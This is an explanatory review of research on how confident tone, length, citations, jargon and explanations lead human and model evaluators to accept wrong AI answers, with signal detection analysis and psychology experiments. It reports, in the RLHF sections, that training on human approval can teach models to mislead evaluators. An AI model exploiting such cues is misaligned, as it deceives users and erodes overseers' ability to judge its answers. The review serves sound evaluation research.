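# Surface features that make incorrect AI answers convincing to evaluators

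## Surface features, correctness and how misjudgement is measured

People who use AI systems have to decide whether to believe the answers, and often a second AI system decides for them. Both sometimes accept a wrong answer because it sounds certain, is long, cites sources or uses the vocabulary of the field. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied this with different materials and sometimes use different terms, so the terms need some care.

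Suppose someone asks an AI system at what temperature water boils at an altitude of 3,000 metres. The right answer is about 90 °C. A plain wrong answer would be "Maybe 100 °C." A polished answer with the same error would be "Water boils at 100 °C. The boiling point is the temperature at which a liquid's vapour pressure equals the pressure of the surrounding atmosphere." This version drops "maybe", adds a technical term and is several times as long, but the temperature is still wrong. The added sentence is true, and a careful reader could even use it to find the mistake, since air pressure is lower at 3,000 metres, but a reader in a hurry may only take it as a sign that the writer knows some physics.

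A *surface feature* is a property of an answer's presentation that can change while the answer's correctness stays the same. Tone, length and headings are clear examples. Explanations and citations are harder to classify because an evaluator can also check them, which is a proper way to use them. They act as surface features when their mere presence affects the evaluator's judgement.

An *evaluator* is any person or model that decides whether an answer is correct, or which of two answers is better. A language model in this role is a *model judge*. To tell whether an evaluator misjudged an answer, researchers need a *reference label*, the best available verdict on whether the answer is correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) took the labels for questions about a long passage from three to five people, who settled the right choice without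 a time limit. They labelled a computer program correct if it passed all of its tests, of which there were 34 on average. Such labels can also be wrong, since a program may pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried, so a rate of misjudgement is always relative to the labels used.

Developers also use human judgements to train models, mostly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People judge a collection of answers, and developers train a *reward model* to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes a reward model as typically a language model that outputs a single score instead of text. The score predicts human approval, which follows correctness only imperfectly. If people tend to approve assertive or wordy answers,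 the reward model can learn to favour them too, and the language model can then get higher scores without being right more often. Wen and colleagues report that people accepted more wrong answers after RLHF than before it, but others dispute this result.

### When a surface feature is worth relying on

Relying on surface features is sometimes reasonable, because most evaluators cannot check most answers in full and an answer's presentation can be evidence of whether it is correct. Psychologists use the term *cue validity* for how strongly a feature is actually associated with what one wants to know, here correctness, in a given set of cases.

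Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct, and 45 of the correct answers cite a source but only 10 of the wrong ones do. Then 45 of the 55 answers with a citation, or 82%, are correct. An evaluator who can't check any of the answers can still judge 75 of the 100 correctly by the crude rule of accepting those with a citation and rejecting the rest. Accepting every answer would get only 60 right.

Now suppose the system starts attaching a citation to every answer. The evaluator still follows the rule, so they accept all 100 answers and judge 60 of them correctly. Before the change, they accepted 10 of the 40 wrong answers, and now they accept all 40. The evaluator is as careful as before, but citations no longer correlate with correctness, and someone who sees only the answers has no easy way to notice.

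Writing fluent technical prose used to take some knowledge of the subject, but a language model can produce it whether or not the content is right. Training may also make human approval a less accurate guide to correctness. Wen and colleagues appeal to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Here the measure is human approval, which developers train the model to obtain.

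A feature's cue validity, or how well it predicts correctness, depends on the set of answers. Length may correlate with correctness in one model's answers to school questions but not in another model's legal memos. An experiment that gives correct and wrong answers the same polish sets the validity of polish to zero, which reveals evaluators' reliance on it but does not establish that this reliance is harmful elsewhere.

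### Two error rates, and two ways for them to change

An evaluator who accepts or rejects answers can make two kinds of error. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts. Many papers call it the false positive rate, and some report its complement, the share of wrong answers that the evaluator rejects. The *false rejection rate* is the share of correct answers that the evaluator rejects.

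If an evaluator's false acceptance rate goes up when the answers are polished, the evaluator might have become worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, or readier to accept answers of any kind. Signal detection theory is the standard way to separate these two possibilities. Psychologists first applied it in studies of perception, where a listener has to say whether there was a faint tone or only silence, and later in fields as different as lie detection and industrial inspection. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas.

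The theory assumes that each answer seems to the evaluator to have some amount of support. Correct answers seem better supported than wrong ones on average, but the two groups overlap, so some wrong answers seem better supported than some correct ones. The evaluator accepts an answer when its apparent support is above a certain level, called the *acceptance threshold*. The evaluator's *discrimination* is how far apart the two groups are in apparent support.

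Let H be the share of correct answers that the evaluator accepts and F the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts, which is the false acceptance rate. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle: z(0.5) is 0, and z(0.05) is about −1.64. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Discrimination, written d', is 0 for an evaluator who cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones, and it rises as the evaluator gets better at telling them apart. The threshold, written c, is 0 when the evaluator leans neither way, negative when the evaluator is inclined to accept answers, and positive when the evaluator is inclined to reject them.

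In an invented example, an evaluator judges 100 answers, 60 correct and 40 wrong. When the answers are written plainly, the evaluator accepts 48 of the correct ones and 12 of the wrong ones, so H is 0.80 and F is 0.30. When the same answers are polished, the evaluator accepts 54 of the correct ones and 20 of the wrong ones, so H is 0.90 and F is 0.50.

Accuracy hardly changes. The evaluator judges 76 answers correctly in plain form (48 correct answers accepted, 28 wrong ones rejected) and 74 in polished form (54 and 20). But the false acceptance rate rises from 30% to 50%. The false rejection rate falls from 20% to 10%, which nearly offsets that rise in the count of correct verdicts. If 80 of the 100 answers were correct and the evaluator accepted the same shares of correct and wrong answers as before, polishing would raise accuracy from 78% to 82%, even though half of the wrong answers would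 be accepted.

Most of the rise in false acceptance comes from a lower threshold. The threshold, c, falls from about −0.16 to about −0.64, while discrimination, d', falls from about 1.37 to about 1.28. The change in threshold alone would have raised false acceptance from 30% to about 48%, and the change in discrimination alone would have raised it to about 31%. With so few answers, each estimate of d' has a standard error of about 0.3, so the small drop is not evidence that discrimination worsened.

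The two problems need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov mention quality-control inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because they become less willing to call an item faulty. Remedies based on this finding would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at seeing faults. Similarly, an evaluator with a lowered threshold for accepting answers might do better if told to be stricter, but would also reject more correct answers. An evaluator who cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones needs more time, more knowledge or a better way to check them.

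It would be wrong, though, to conclude that a lower threshold is the harmless kind of change. In the example the evaluator gives every polished answer some extra credit, whether it is correct or not. That looks like a pure change of threshold because every answer got the polish. Suppose instead that only some answers carry it, and that the evaluator reacts to each of them just as before:

| Answers that carry the polish | Correct accepted (of 60) | Wrong accepted (of 40) | Accuracy | d' | c |
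|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 12 | 76% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| All | 54 | 20 | 74% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Only the wrong ones | 48 | 20 | 68% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Only the correct ones | 54 | 12 | 82% | 1.81 | −0.38 |

The evaluator has the same habit of favouring polished answers in every row. This helps when polished answers tend to be correct, but when they tend to be wrong, it leads to poor discrimination between correct and incorrect answers. An experiment that polishes every answer can show that the habit exists, but its harm in practice depends on cue validity, or how well polish predicts correctness, which researchers have to measure separately.

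The measures d' and c separate discrimination from threshold cleanly only if the impressions made by correct and by wrong answers both follow a normal curve with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-spread assumption particularly suspect, and add that nobody can test it with yes-or-no verdicts alone. If the spreads differ, a pure change of threshold will look partly like a change in discrimination. Shares of exactly 0% or 100% are also a problem, because z is then infinite. Researchers adjust the counts slightly in these cases, and when an evaluator is close to perfect on either correct or wrong answers, the results depend heavily on the adjustment.

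### The same measures in real data

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, showed 14 model judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, with or without a plausible explanation supporting the answer. Of the proposed answers, 84 were correct and 96 were wrong. The results were very like those in the invented case. On average, the judges accepted 57.6% of the wrong answers without explanations and between 70.1% and 71.4% with them, depending on the type of explanation. They also rejected far fewer correct answers when explanations were included. Accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3%. The average c fell by 0.39 to 0.45, with no clear change in d'. One judge, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate even though it accepted 8 to 10 points more of the wrong answers. Two of the 14 judges instead rejected more wrong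 answers when an explanation came with them.

Added detail does not always lower the threshold for accepting an answer. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five model judges check restaurant recommendations that came with more or less detailed accounts of how an assistant had reached them. Every planted error could be detected from the reviews shown, and the judges caught more than 99% of them at every level of detail. But they rejected more correct recommendations as the accounts grew longer. The most affected judge's false rejection rate rose from 58% to 96%. The sign of c is reversed in this study because rejecting counts as the "yes" response, so a more negative value means more suspicion. Because the judges caught nearly all the errors, the rates of missed errors and false rejections are safer to interpret than d' and c.

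*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting faked videos. When the AI's advice contradicted a person's first judgement, people adopted it in 34% of cases where it was correct and about 20% where it was wrong. Those rates give a d' of only about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take either. Most of the advice was just a label or a probability, with little presentation that could impress people, but the result is still a reason not to assume that evaluators of AI output are credulous by default.

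### Verdicts, preferences and trust ratings

The discussion so far covers *correctness verdicts*, where an evaluator judges an answer right or wrong and a researcher compares that judgement with a reference label. In many studies, researchers measure something else and then describe the result as people being fooled.

A *preference* is a choice between two answers. On Chatbot Arena, users enter a question, read the outputs of two models and pick the better one. Such a choice measures discrimination directly when a researcher pairs a correct answer with a wrong one and asks which is correct. The evaluator then only has to compare the two answers, without applying a threshold, and the share of right choices is the measure of discrimination. An evaluator with a d' of 1.37 should choose correctly about 83% of the time, according to the formula in Stanislaw and Todorov.

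In most preference datasets, both answers may be correct or both may be wrong, and evaluators are usually asked which is better. Someone who picks a longer answer with headings may just find it easier to use, without being misled by it. Someone who chooses between two wrong answers may believe neither. So a preference for polished answers shows that evaluators like polish, but not whether polish would make them accept a wrong answer as correct.

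A *trust rating* records how much confidence an evaluator has in an answer, or in the system behind it, on a scale of perhaps 1 to 7. A higher rating isn't necessarily a mistake, since the answer may deserve it, and a person who moves from 3 to 4 may still check the answer. Ratings are more informative when evaluators rate the chance that a particular answer is correct and the researcher has a correctness label for it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) collected such ratings and found that longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell correct answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination for such data is the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means chance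 performance, and 1 means perfect separation.

Researchers can also turn ratings into verdicts by setting a threshold. Wen and colleagues asked people for their confidence in steps of 25 points and counted anything above 50% as acceptance. Under that rule, raising confidence in a wrong answer from 50% to 75% counts as a new error, but raising it from 75% to 100% does not change the false acceptance rate. They also paid their evaluators in a way that discouraged the 50% answer, so they warn against reading the ratings as true probabilities.

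## Psychology experiments on jargon, fluency and empty explanations

Before language models existed, psychologists studied how people respond to experts who sound learned but explain nothing. Their experiments measured different things, though writers often cite them together as proof that jargon fools people. Technical language might make people more satisfied with an explanation, raise their opinion of its author, or lead them to accept a false statement as true. Few of the experiments tested for the last effect, which is the only one that counts towards a false acceptance rate.

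### A lecture without content

In the best-known study, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly (1973) tested whether a meaningless lecture, if impressive enough, could leave experienced students satisfied that they had learned something, according to Knight's summary of their hypothesis in *The Dr. Fox Effect*. They hired an actor, introduced him as Dr. Fox with an invented biography, and had him speak about mathematical game theory and the education of physicians, a subject he knew nothing about. Armstrong (1980) describes an hour of double talk, contradictions and irrelevant jokes, followed by half an hour of discussion. The 55 listeners, in three audiences, were highly educated people such as psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers. In a questionnaire they rated the lecture as clear and stimulating, and none realised it was nonsense.

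It is hard to say what impressed them, because the actor's manner, his credentials and the technical subject were all present at once, and no other audience heard him give a lecture with real content. In a follow-up whose abstract Discover quotes, 207 students watched lectures that differed both in content and in how "seductive" the delivery was, then rated the lecture and took a 26-item test. Students rated the seductive lectures higher, and when the delivery was seductive, their ratings no longer reflected how much content there was. But they also scored higher on the test after seductive lectures.

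The original claim was that the audience believed it had learned something. Peer and Babad, in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, repeated the study four decades later and asked students directly whether they had learned anything. Students enjoyed the empty lecture in every sample, as the 1973 audiences had, but they did not believe they had learned from it. FORRT's *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. Although the Dr. Fox lecture is decent evidence that people can like a talk without content, it is therefore poor evidence that they come away believing it.

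### Irrelevant neuroscience

Written explanations are easier to control than lectures. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) paired each of 18 psychology findings with a good or a bad explanation. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble taking the point of view of someone who doesn't know it. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Either explanation could include the remark that brain scans point to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. This remark adds nothing to either explanation.

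Participants rated how satisfying they found each explanation. The 81 novices and the 22 students in a neuroscience course rated bad explanations higher when an irrelevant remark about the brain was added. The 48 neuroscience experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower when the remark was added. Taking one neuroscience course evidently did not prevent the effect, though 22 students are too few to support a broader conclusion.

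*Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015) describes flaws in the design. The explanations with neuroscience were longer than those without. The extra words also interrupted the explanation and moved the circular part into its own sentence, which may have made the circularity harder to spot. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues moved the irrelevant neuroscience sentence to the end and ran four new experiments with a total of 385 students. In the first experiment, adding the sentence raised ratings by 0.88 points on a seven-point scale, more than the 0.70-point difference between good and circular explanations. The increase was about the same for good explanations as for circular ones.

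Fernandez-Duque and colleagues then added irrelevant sentences from other fields. In their second experiment, a neuroscience sentence raised ratings by 0.48 points, 0.31 more than a social science sentence of similar length. In the third, explanations with irrelevant neuroscience were rated 0.33 points higher than those with irrelevant material from genetics, physics, mathematics and other "hard" sciences. Length and the general prestige of science can't explain all of neuroscience's effect. The researchers suspect that people regard the brain as the best explanation of anything mental, so any mention of it seems to answer the question.

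In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor proposed a broader reason, that people prefer reductive explanations, which refer to smaller parts or more basic processes. They gave 259 people explanations from six sciences, some of which included an irrelevant detail from the next more basic science. For example, an account of why male lizards bob their heads at each other ended with a remark about testosterone. The versions of each explanation differed in length by at most four words. Explanations with the lower-level detail averaged 1.26 on a scale from −3 to 3, against 1.04 for those without it. But when each science was analysed separately, the difference was statistically significant only in psychology. It was marginal in physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience, and in social science the explanations without the detail were rated higher.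 These results only weakly support a general preference for reduction, and psychology may still be a special case.

Jargon itself seems to matter little to the appeal of neuroscience explanations. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) compared a version that used terms such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe" with one that used only "brain scans" and "visual area". The technical terms made no significant difference to ratings, but explanations that mentioned the brain averaged 0.29, against −0.03 for those that did not. (The ratings without neuroscience came from an earlier experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to that group.) Readers were responding more to the subject of the added sentence than to how technical it sounded, although people often cite this line of research as evidence about jargon.

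It is difficult to judge how much such differences matter. Discover's *Critiquing a Classic* objected to the 2008 study that nobody can say whether a given gap on a rating scale is a lot or a little. A choice between explanations is easier to interpret. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins showed about 260 people a good and a bad explanation side by side and asked which was more satisfying, with "both are equal" as a third option:

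| Which explanation mentioned the brain | Share of trials on which people chose the good one |
|---|---|
| Neither | 63.5% |
| Both | 72.0% |
| Only the bad one | 51.7% |

References to the brain made people worse at picking the better explanation only when they appeared in the worse one alone, not when they appeared in both. Polish has the same effect in the invented example of an evaluator who favours polished answers. Of all the neuroscience experiments here, this one comes closest to measuring discrimination, although people chose the explanation they found more satisfying, not the one they thought was correct. The drop was mostly due to the undergraduates. Online workers chose the good explanation about as often when only the bad one mentioned the brain as when neither did.

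### How well the neuroscience effect has held up

The related claim that brain images make scientific reasoning more convincing has replicated poorly. McCabe and Castel reported in 2008 that readers found the reasoning in a science article better when it came with a brain scan. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports ten replications with nearly 2,000 people. When the results were combined with the original data, the effect was close to zero. In Fernandez-Duque and colleagues' first experiment, students were no more impressed by a neuroscience sentence with a brain picture than by the sentence alone.

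The effect of text is more robust, but it varies a lot. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (2024), by Pearl Väth and her coauthors, reports a classroom version run for more than a decade with 887 biology and biochemistry students. The students rated explanations of a single finding on a scale from −2 to 2. They gave the good explanation 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, and the bad explanation about 0 either way. If anything, the irrelevant neuroscience made these students more critical.

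Väth and colleagues then tested 430 people online with all 18 findings. Here the irrelevant neuroscience did raise ratings among people with little expertise, but the effect shrank as expertise rose, and experts rated bad explanations lower when they mentioned the brain. At every level of expertise, people rated good explanations only slightly higher than bad ones, and some experts gave 2 or 3 points out of 3 to explanations that merely restated the finding. Expertise in neuroscience helped people discount irrelevant neuroscience, which is a narrower skill than noticing that an explanation is circular. General reasoning ability did not offer the same protection. In experiments by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, students who did well on logic puzzles were about as susceptible to irrelevant neuroscience as the others.

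Ratings in the online study varied between findings about as much as they did between good and bad explanations. The finding from the classroom showed the same pattern online as in class. The variation between findings is a reason for caution about the replications, because several reuse some or all of the 2008 materials and so share any quirks in them.

Bennett and McLaughlin combined 60 experiments with 13,800 participants. According to Väth and colleagues, they found that adding neuroscience had a mild but highly significant effect on laypeople. The effect was stronger when the same people saw material with and without neuroscience. This may be why Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, who used that design, found larger effects than Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, who showed each person only one kind. The effect was also stronger on people's satisfaction and sense of having understood than on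 jury verdicts or judgements of how convincing something was. So it seems to weaken as the question gets closer to whether people believe what they have read.

### When obscurity impresses readers

Equations are a clearer example of material that readers may not understand. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to read the abstracts of two published studies and rate the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing among foragers and the other about the job prospects of former prisoners. He added a sentence to one of them, chosen at random, that presented a mathematical model of "sequential effects" with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects, and the symbols in the equation didn't stand for anything in either study.

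On average, people rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the other one. That is a little over a fifth of a standard deviation, so it is a small effect. It depended on the reader's field:

| Field of degree | People | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
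| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

Experience reading research did not weaken the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson presumes that people without mathematical training couldn't evaluate the equation, but he did not test this, and people who choose different degrees differ in many other ways. He also did not test an equally irrelevant sentence in plain words, so some of the advantage may come from the promise of a model rather than from the equation. His participants judged the quality of real research and never had to decide whether a false claim was true.

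Eriksson points to *The Guru Effect* (2010), in which the philosopher and cognitive scientist Dan Sperber explains why readers might think better of a text because they can't follow part of it. We normally treat obscurity as a fault in a writer, but readers who already trust the writer tend to assume that there is something worth understanding. If they then fail to understand it, they naturally conclude that the thought is deep, and the writer's reputation grows. Admirers who compare notes can strengthen each other's impression without any of them having understood the text. His explanation depends on the reader already seeing some authority in the writer or the text. The abstracts in Eriksson's experiment had no famous author, but they were plainly academic research, and mathematics itself carries authority for many readers.

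Armstrong took passages from management journals and varied how hard they were to read while keeping the content the same. The 32 academics who read them rated the research as more competent when the wording was harder. Apparently, readers who expect serious researchers to write difficult prose can take difficulty as a sign of ability.

### Processing fluency and the case against long words

Research on *processing fluency*, the ease with which someone takes in information, gives reason to expect the opposite. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people short statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background, and asked whether each statement was true. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about half the time, as expected from guessing, and the easy-to-read ones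 somewhat more often. The usual interpretation is that people take ease of reading as a sign that a statement is familiar, and familiarity as a sign that it is true.

Unlike in most of the research on neuroscience and equations, participants in this experiment judged whether statements were true. But colour contrast is very different from the style of an answer, and the statements were isolated trivia that most people had little other basis for judging. The experiment did not test jargon directly, but if its result extends to wording, jargon should make a statement less believable, because unfamiliar terms are hard to read.

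In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), Daniel Oppenheimer took admission essays for graduate study in English literature and replaced words with longer ones from a thesaurus. The 71 students who judged the essays were less inclined to admit the applicant the more complex the wording was. Words from a thesaurus often fit badly, so the students may have been reacting to clumsy writing. In another experiment he therefore simplified the abstract of a sociology dissertation, and readers thought the simpler version's author was more intelligent. An awkward typeface had a similar effect to long words, but when the text was hard to read because of obviously faint printing, readers did not hold this against the author.

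The result with faint printing suggests that what readers conclude from difficulty depends on what they blame for it, which could reconcile Oppenheimer with Eriksson and Armstrong. Someone who reads an admission essay full of inflated words can see that simpler ones would have done and blames the writer, but someone with no training in mathematics can't tell whether an equation was necessary and may blame their own ignorance. The amount of difficult text probably matters too. Oppenheimer's long words slowed the reader down throughout, whereas Eriksson's equation was one sentence at the end of a readable abstract, and a remark about brain scans is hardly difficult. None of these experiments varied both the amount of difficulty and the reader's ability to see that it was needless, so this explanation is still a conjecture.

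If this is right, the most impressive text would be easy to read but contain a few technical terms that the reader can't check and doesn't suspect of being padding. Language models can easily write like this. A wrong answer in this style could be more convincing because it is fluent and seems expert, while an answer overloaded with terminology might put readers off.

The experiments do not settle whether it would also get more wrong answers accepted. Dr. Fox's listeners and most of the people who read about brain scans reported satisfaction. Participants in the experiments by Eriksson, Armstrong and Oppenheimer judged the quality of a text or the ability of its author, and technical or difficult language raised these judgements in some cases and lowered them in others. A study by Silas and colleagues (2021) looked at something closer to real decisions. According to Väth and colleagues, it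 found that poor scientific communication significantly affected people's intentions to get vaccinated against COVID-19. But intending to get vaccinated is different from judging whether a particular statement is correct.

No one seems to have directly tested how jargon affects people's judgments of AI answers. Such a test would take correct and wrong answers, add technical terms to some of them without changing what they claim, and compare people's verdicts with reference labels. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for jargon alone. Hosking and colleagues earlier varied the complexity of whole answers, and other researchers have measured how reward models respond to jargon.

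## Rewriting experiments on confidence and length with human evaluators

In a *rewriting experiment*, a researcher changes one surface feature of an answer, keeps its content as fixed as possible and compares people's verdicts on the two versions. Such a test is missing for jargon, but researchers have run similar experiments on how confident an AI answer sounds and how long it is. Most of these experiments depart from the design in some way, which limits what we can conclude from them.

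### The design and its main weakness

The researcher needs a set of correct and incorrect answers with reference labels. A person or a language model then writes a second version of each answer that differs in the feature being tested. Before comparing verdicts, the researcher has to check that readers notice the change, for example by having a separate group rate how assertive each version is, and that correctness stayed the same, since a rewrite can introduce or remove a mistake. Evaluators then judge the answers. Ideally, each evaluator sees only one version of any answer, so that nobody can guess the purpose of the experiment by comparing versions.

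The effect is the mean difference in acceptance between the versions. For the wrong answers it is

effect = (1/n) Σ [Aᵢ(altered) − Aᵢ(original)]

where n is the number of wrong answers and Aᵢ is the share of evaluators who accept answer i in that version. In the invented example of polished answers, where false acceptance rose from 30% to 50%, the effect is 20 percentage points. The researcher works out the same difference for the correct answers, to tell a lower acceptance threshold from worse discrimination.

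Comparing existing long and short answers is easier than rewriting them, but such answers usually differ in other ways too. Rewriting only partly solves this problem, because rewriters also make changes they weren't asked to make. A model told to make "Maybe 100 °C" sound more certain might also add a reason or tidy the grammar, and evaluators would then be reacting to those changes as well.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose to cancel part of this error by rewriting twice. Suppose the rewriter tidies every text it handles. A comparison of the original with its rewrite then mixes the effect of the feature with the effect of tidying. But if the rewriter also changes the rewrite back, there are two tidy texts, one with the feature and one without it, and the researcher can compare those. Let R be the score that a reward model gives a text. For an answer that originally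 has the feature, the two estimates are

single rewrite: R(original) − R(rewrite without the feature)

double rewrite: R(rewrite of the rewrite, with the feature restored) − R(rewrite without the feature)

Reber and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, using a feature that should make no difference to a reward model: whether the review begins with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did. One review, which began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this single rewrite would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers a review's score by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the review to begin with "It" again, still without typos, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gave the correct estimate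 of zero. Over the whole set, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the other estimates became more biased as the typos increased.

When Reber and colleagues applied double rewriting to several leading reward models, they found a much smaller effect of length than in a plain comparison of long and short texts. They suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons.

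Reber and colleagues' proof that the method works assumes that the rewriter's incidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature. The first assumption is doubtful for length. A model that lengthens an answer adds claims, some of which may be false, and a model that shortens it removes claims, so these side effects do not cancel. The second is doubtful when people accept or reject answers, because an answer that 95% of them already accept has little room to gain from further changes. Reber and colleagues tested the method on reward models and a sentiment classifier, not on people. A researcher who used it with human evaluators would still have to check the rewritten answers for correctness.

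### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Each model did this with no special instruction and with each of four hidden instructions separately. Two of these varied assertiveness, telling the model to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". The other two asked for short words, as if for a child, or for complex language and technical terms, as if from an expert.

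This produced 1,500 outputs, and Hosking and colleagues collected 7,200 annotations on them. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and how complex the outputs were. The third group's ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked, but simple answers also seemed less assertive, so the two features were not independent. Hosking and colleagues asked this group how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, so some of them may have rated how convincing they found it.

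The researchers then looked for errors themselves in 300 outputs for each type of error. Leaving out the cases where a model refused the request, the shares of outputs with a factual error were:

| Hidden instruction | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
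| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found nearly the most. Even if every output the crowdworkers flagged contained an error, they missed at least about 43% of the factual errors in cautious outputs and 91% of those in assertive ones. These false acceptance rates are rough, because the crowdworkers judged all the outputs and the researchers only a subset. The rates also don't show whether the flagged outputs were the ones with errors, so we can't tell whether crowdworkers became less willing to flag assertive outputs in general or less able to tell correct ones from incorrect ones.

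Assertiveness only partly explains why crowdworkers missed errors. They still missed at least 79% of them when the model was given no special instruction, although Hosking and colleagues had told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Workers earned 60 pence per pair of outputs, and the median worker made a little over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes per pair. With so little time to check facts, they must have based many of their verdicts on something else.

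Evaluators may go by their general impression. Hosking and colleagues mixed in some outputs that a model had written for a different request, and told crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still marked these outputs as less factual, although being irrelevant doesn't make an output's facts less accurate. If a bad impression makes people see errors that aren't there, a good impression from an assertive tone could plausibly make them overlook real ones.

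The hidden instructions made the models write new answers instead of changing the tone of existing ones, so this was not a true rewriting experiment. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Models also refused 24% of requests under the cautious instruction, compared with 3.5% without one, so the requests they did answer may have been easier. The true error rate therefore seems to have changed along with the tone, but the evidence is thin. The researchers' percentages correspond to about 6 errors in 48 cautious outputs and 14 in 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The crowdworkers' rates are based on several times as many outputs.

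The researchers concede that the reference labels are not strictly unbiased. The "experts" who made them were the researchers themselves, who had written the instructions and knew what they expected to find. If they searched assertive outputs more thoroughly, some of the extra errors that crowdworkers appeared to miss in those outputs would be an artefact. This problem does not affect the crowdworkers' own verdicts. Crowdworkers were less than a third as likely to report a factual error in an assertive output as in a cautious one.

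Complex language had no comparable effect. Crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors did not differ significantly between the simple and complex versions. The researchers found somewhat fewer errors in the complex versions, so crowdworkers' estimates for those were, if anything, more accurate. Outputs that people perceived as complex were slightly less likely to be marked as wrong, but the link was weaker than for assertiveness. This is the closest thing to the missing test of jargon, and it gives little support to the idea that technical vocabulary alone makes evaluators accept wrong answers. However, summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides may be poor material for such a test, since most readers know roughly what they should contain.

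### Hedges and plain statements

Adding a hedge changes an answer much less than rewriting its whole tone, so the effect of a hedge is easier to isolate. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked 25 people 106 questions about the capitals of countries, chosen so that few of them would know the answers. The participants saw only the opening words of a reply from an imaginary AI agent, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up later.

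Participants relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when it opened with a confident phrase such as "I'm certain it's", and chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time when it hedged. A plain "The answer is" had almost the same effect as an explicit claim of certainty, so people take the absence of a hedge as confidence. Much of the size of these effects probably comes from the set-up, in which participants had only the wording to go by, with no answer to look at and no knowledge of their own to compare it with.

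In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges in a preregistered experiment with 404 people. First-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but...") made participants less confident in the system and less inclined to agree with its answers, and participants' own accuracy rose. Based on an exploratory analysis, the researchers attributed the improvement to less reliance on wrong answers, although some of that reliance remained. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects in the same direction that were not statistically significant. These results are a reason to test the exact wording of a hedge before using it, but they don't establish that the impersonal wording is useless or that the two wordings differ.

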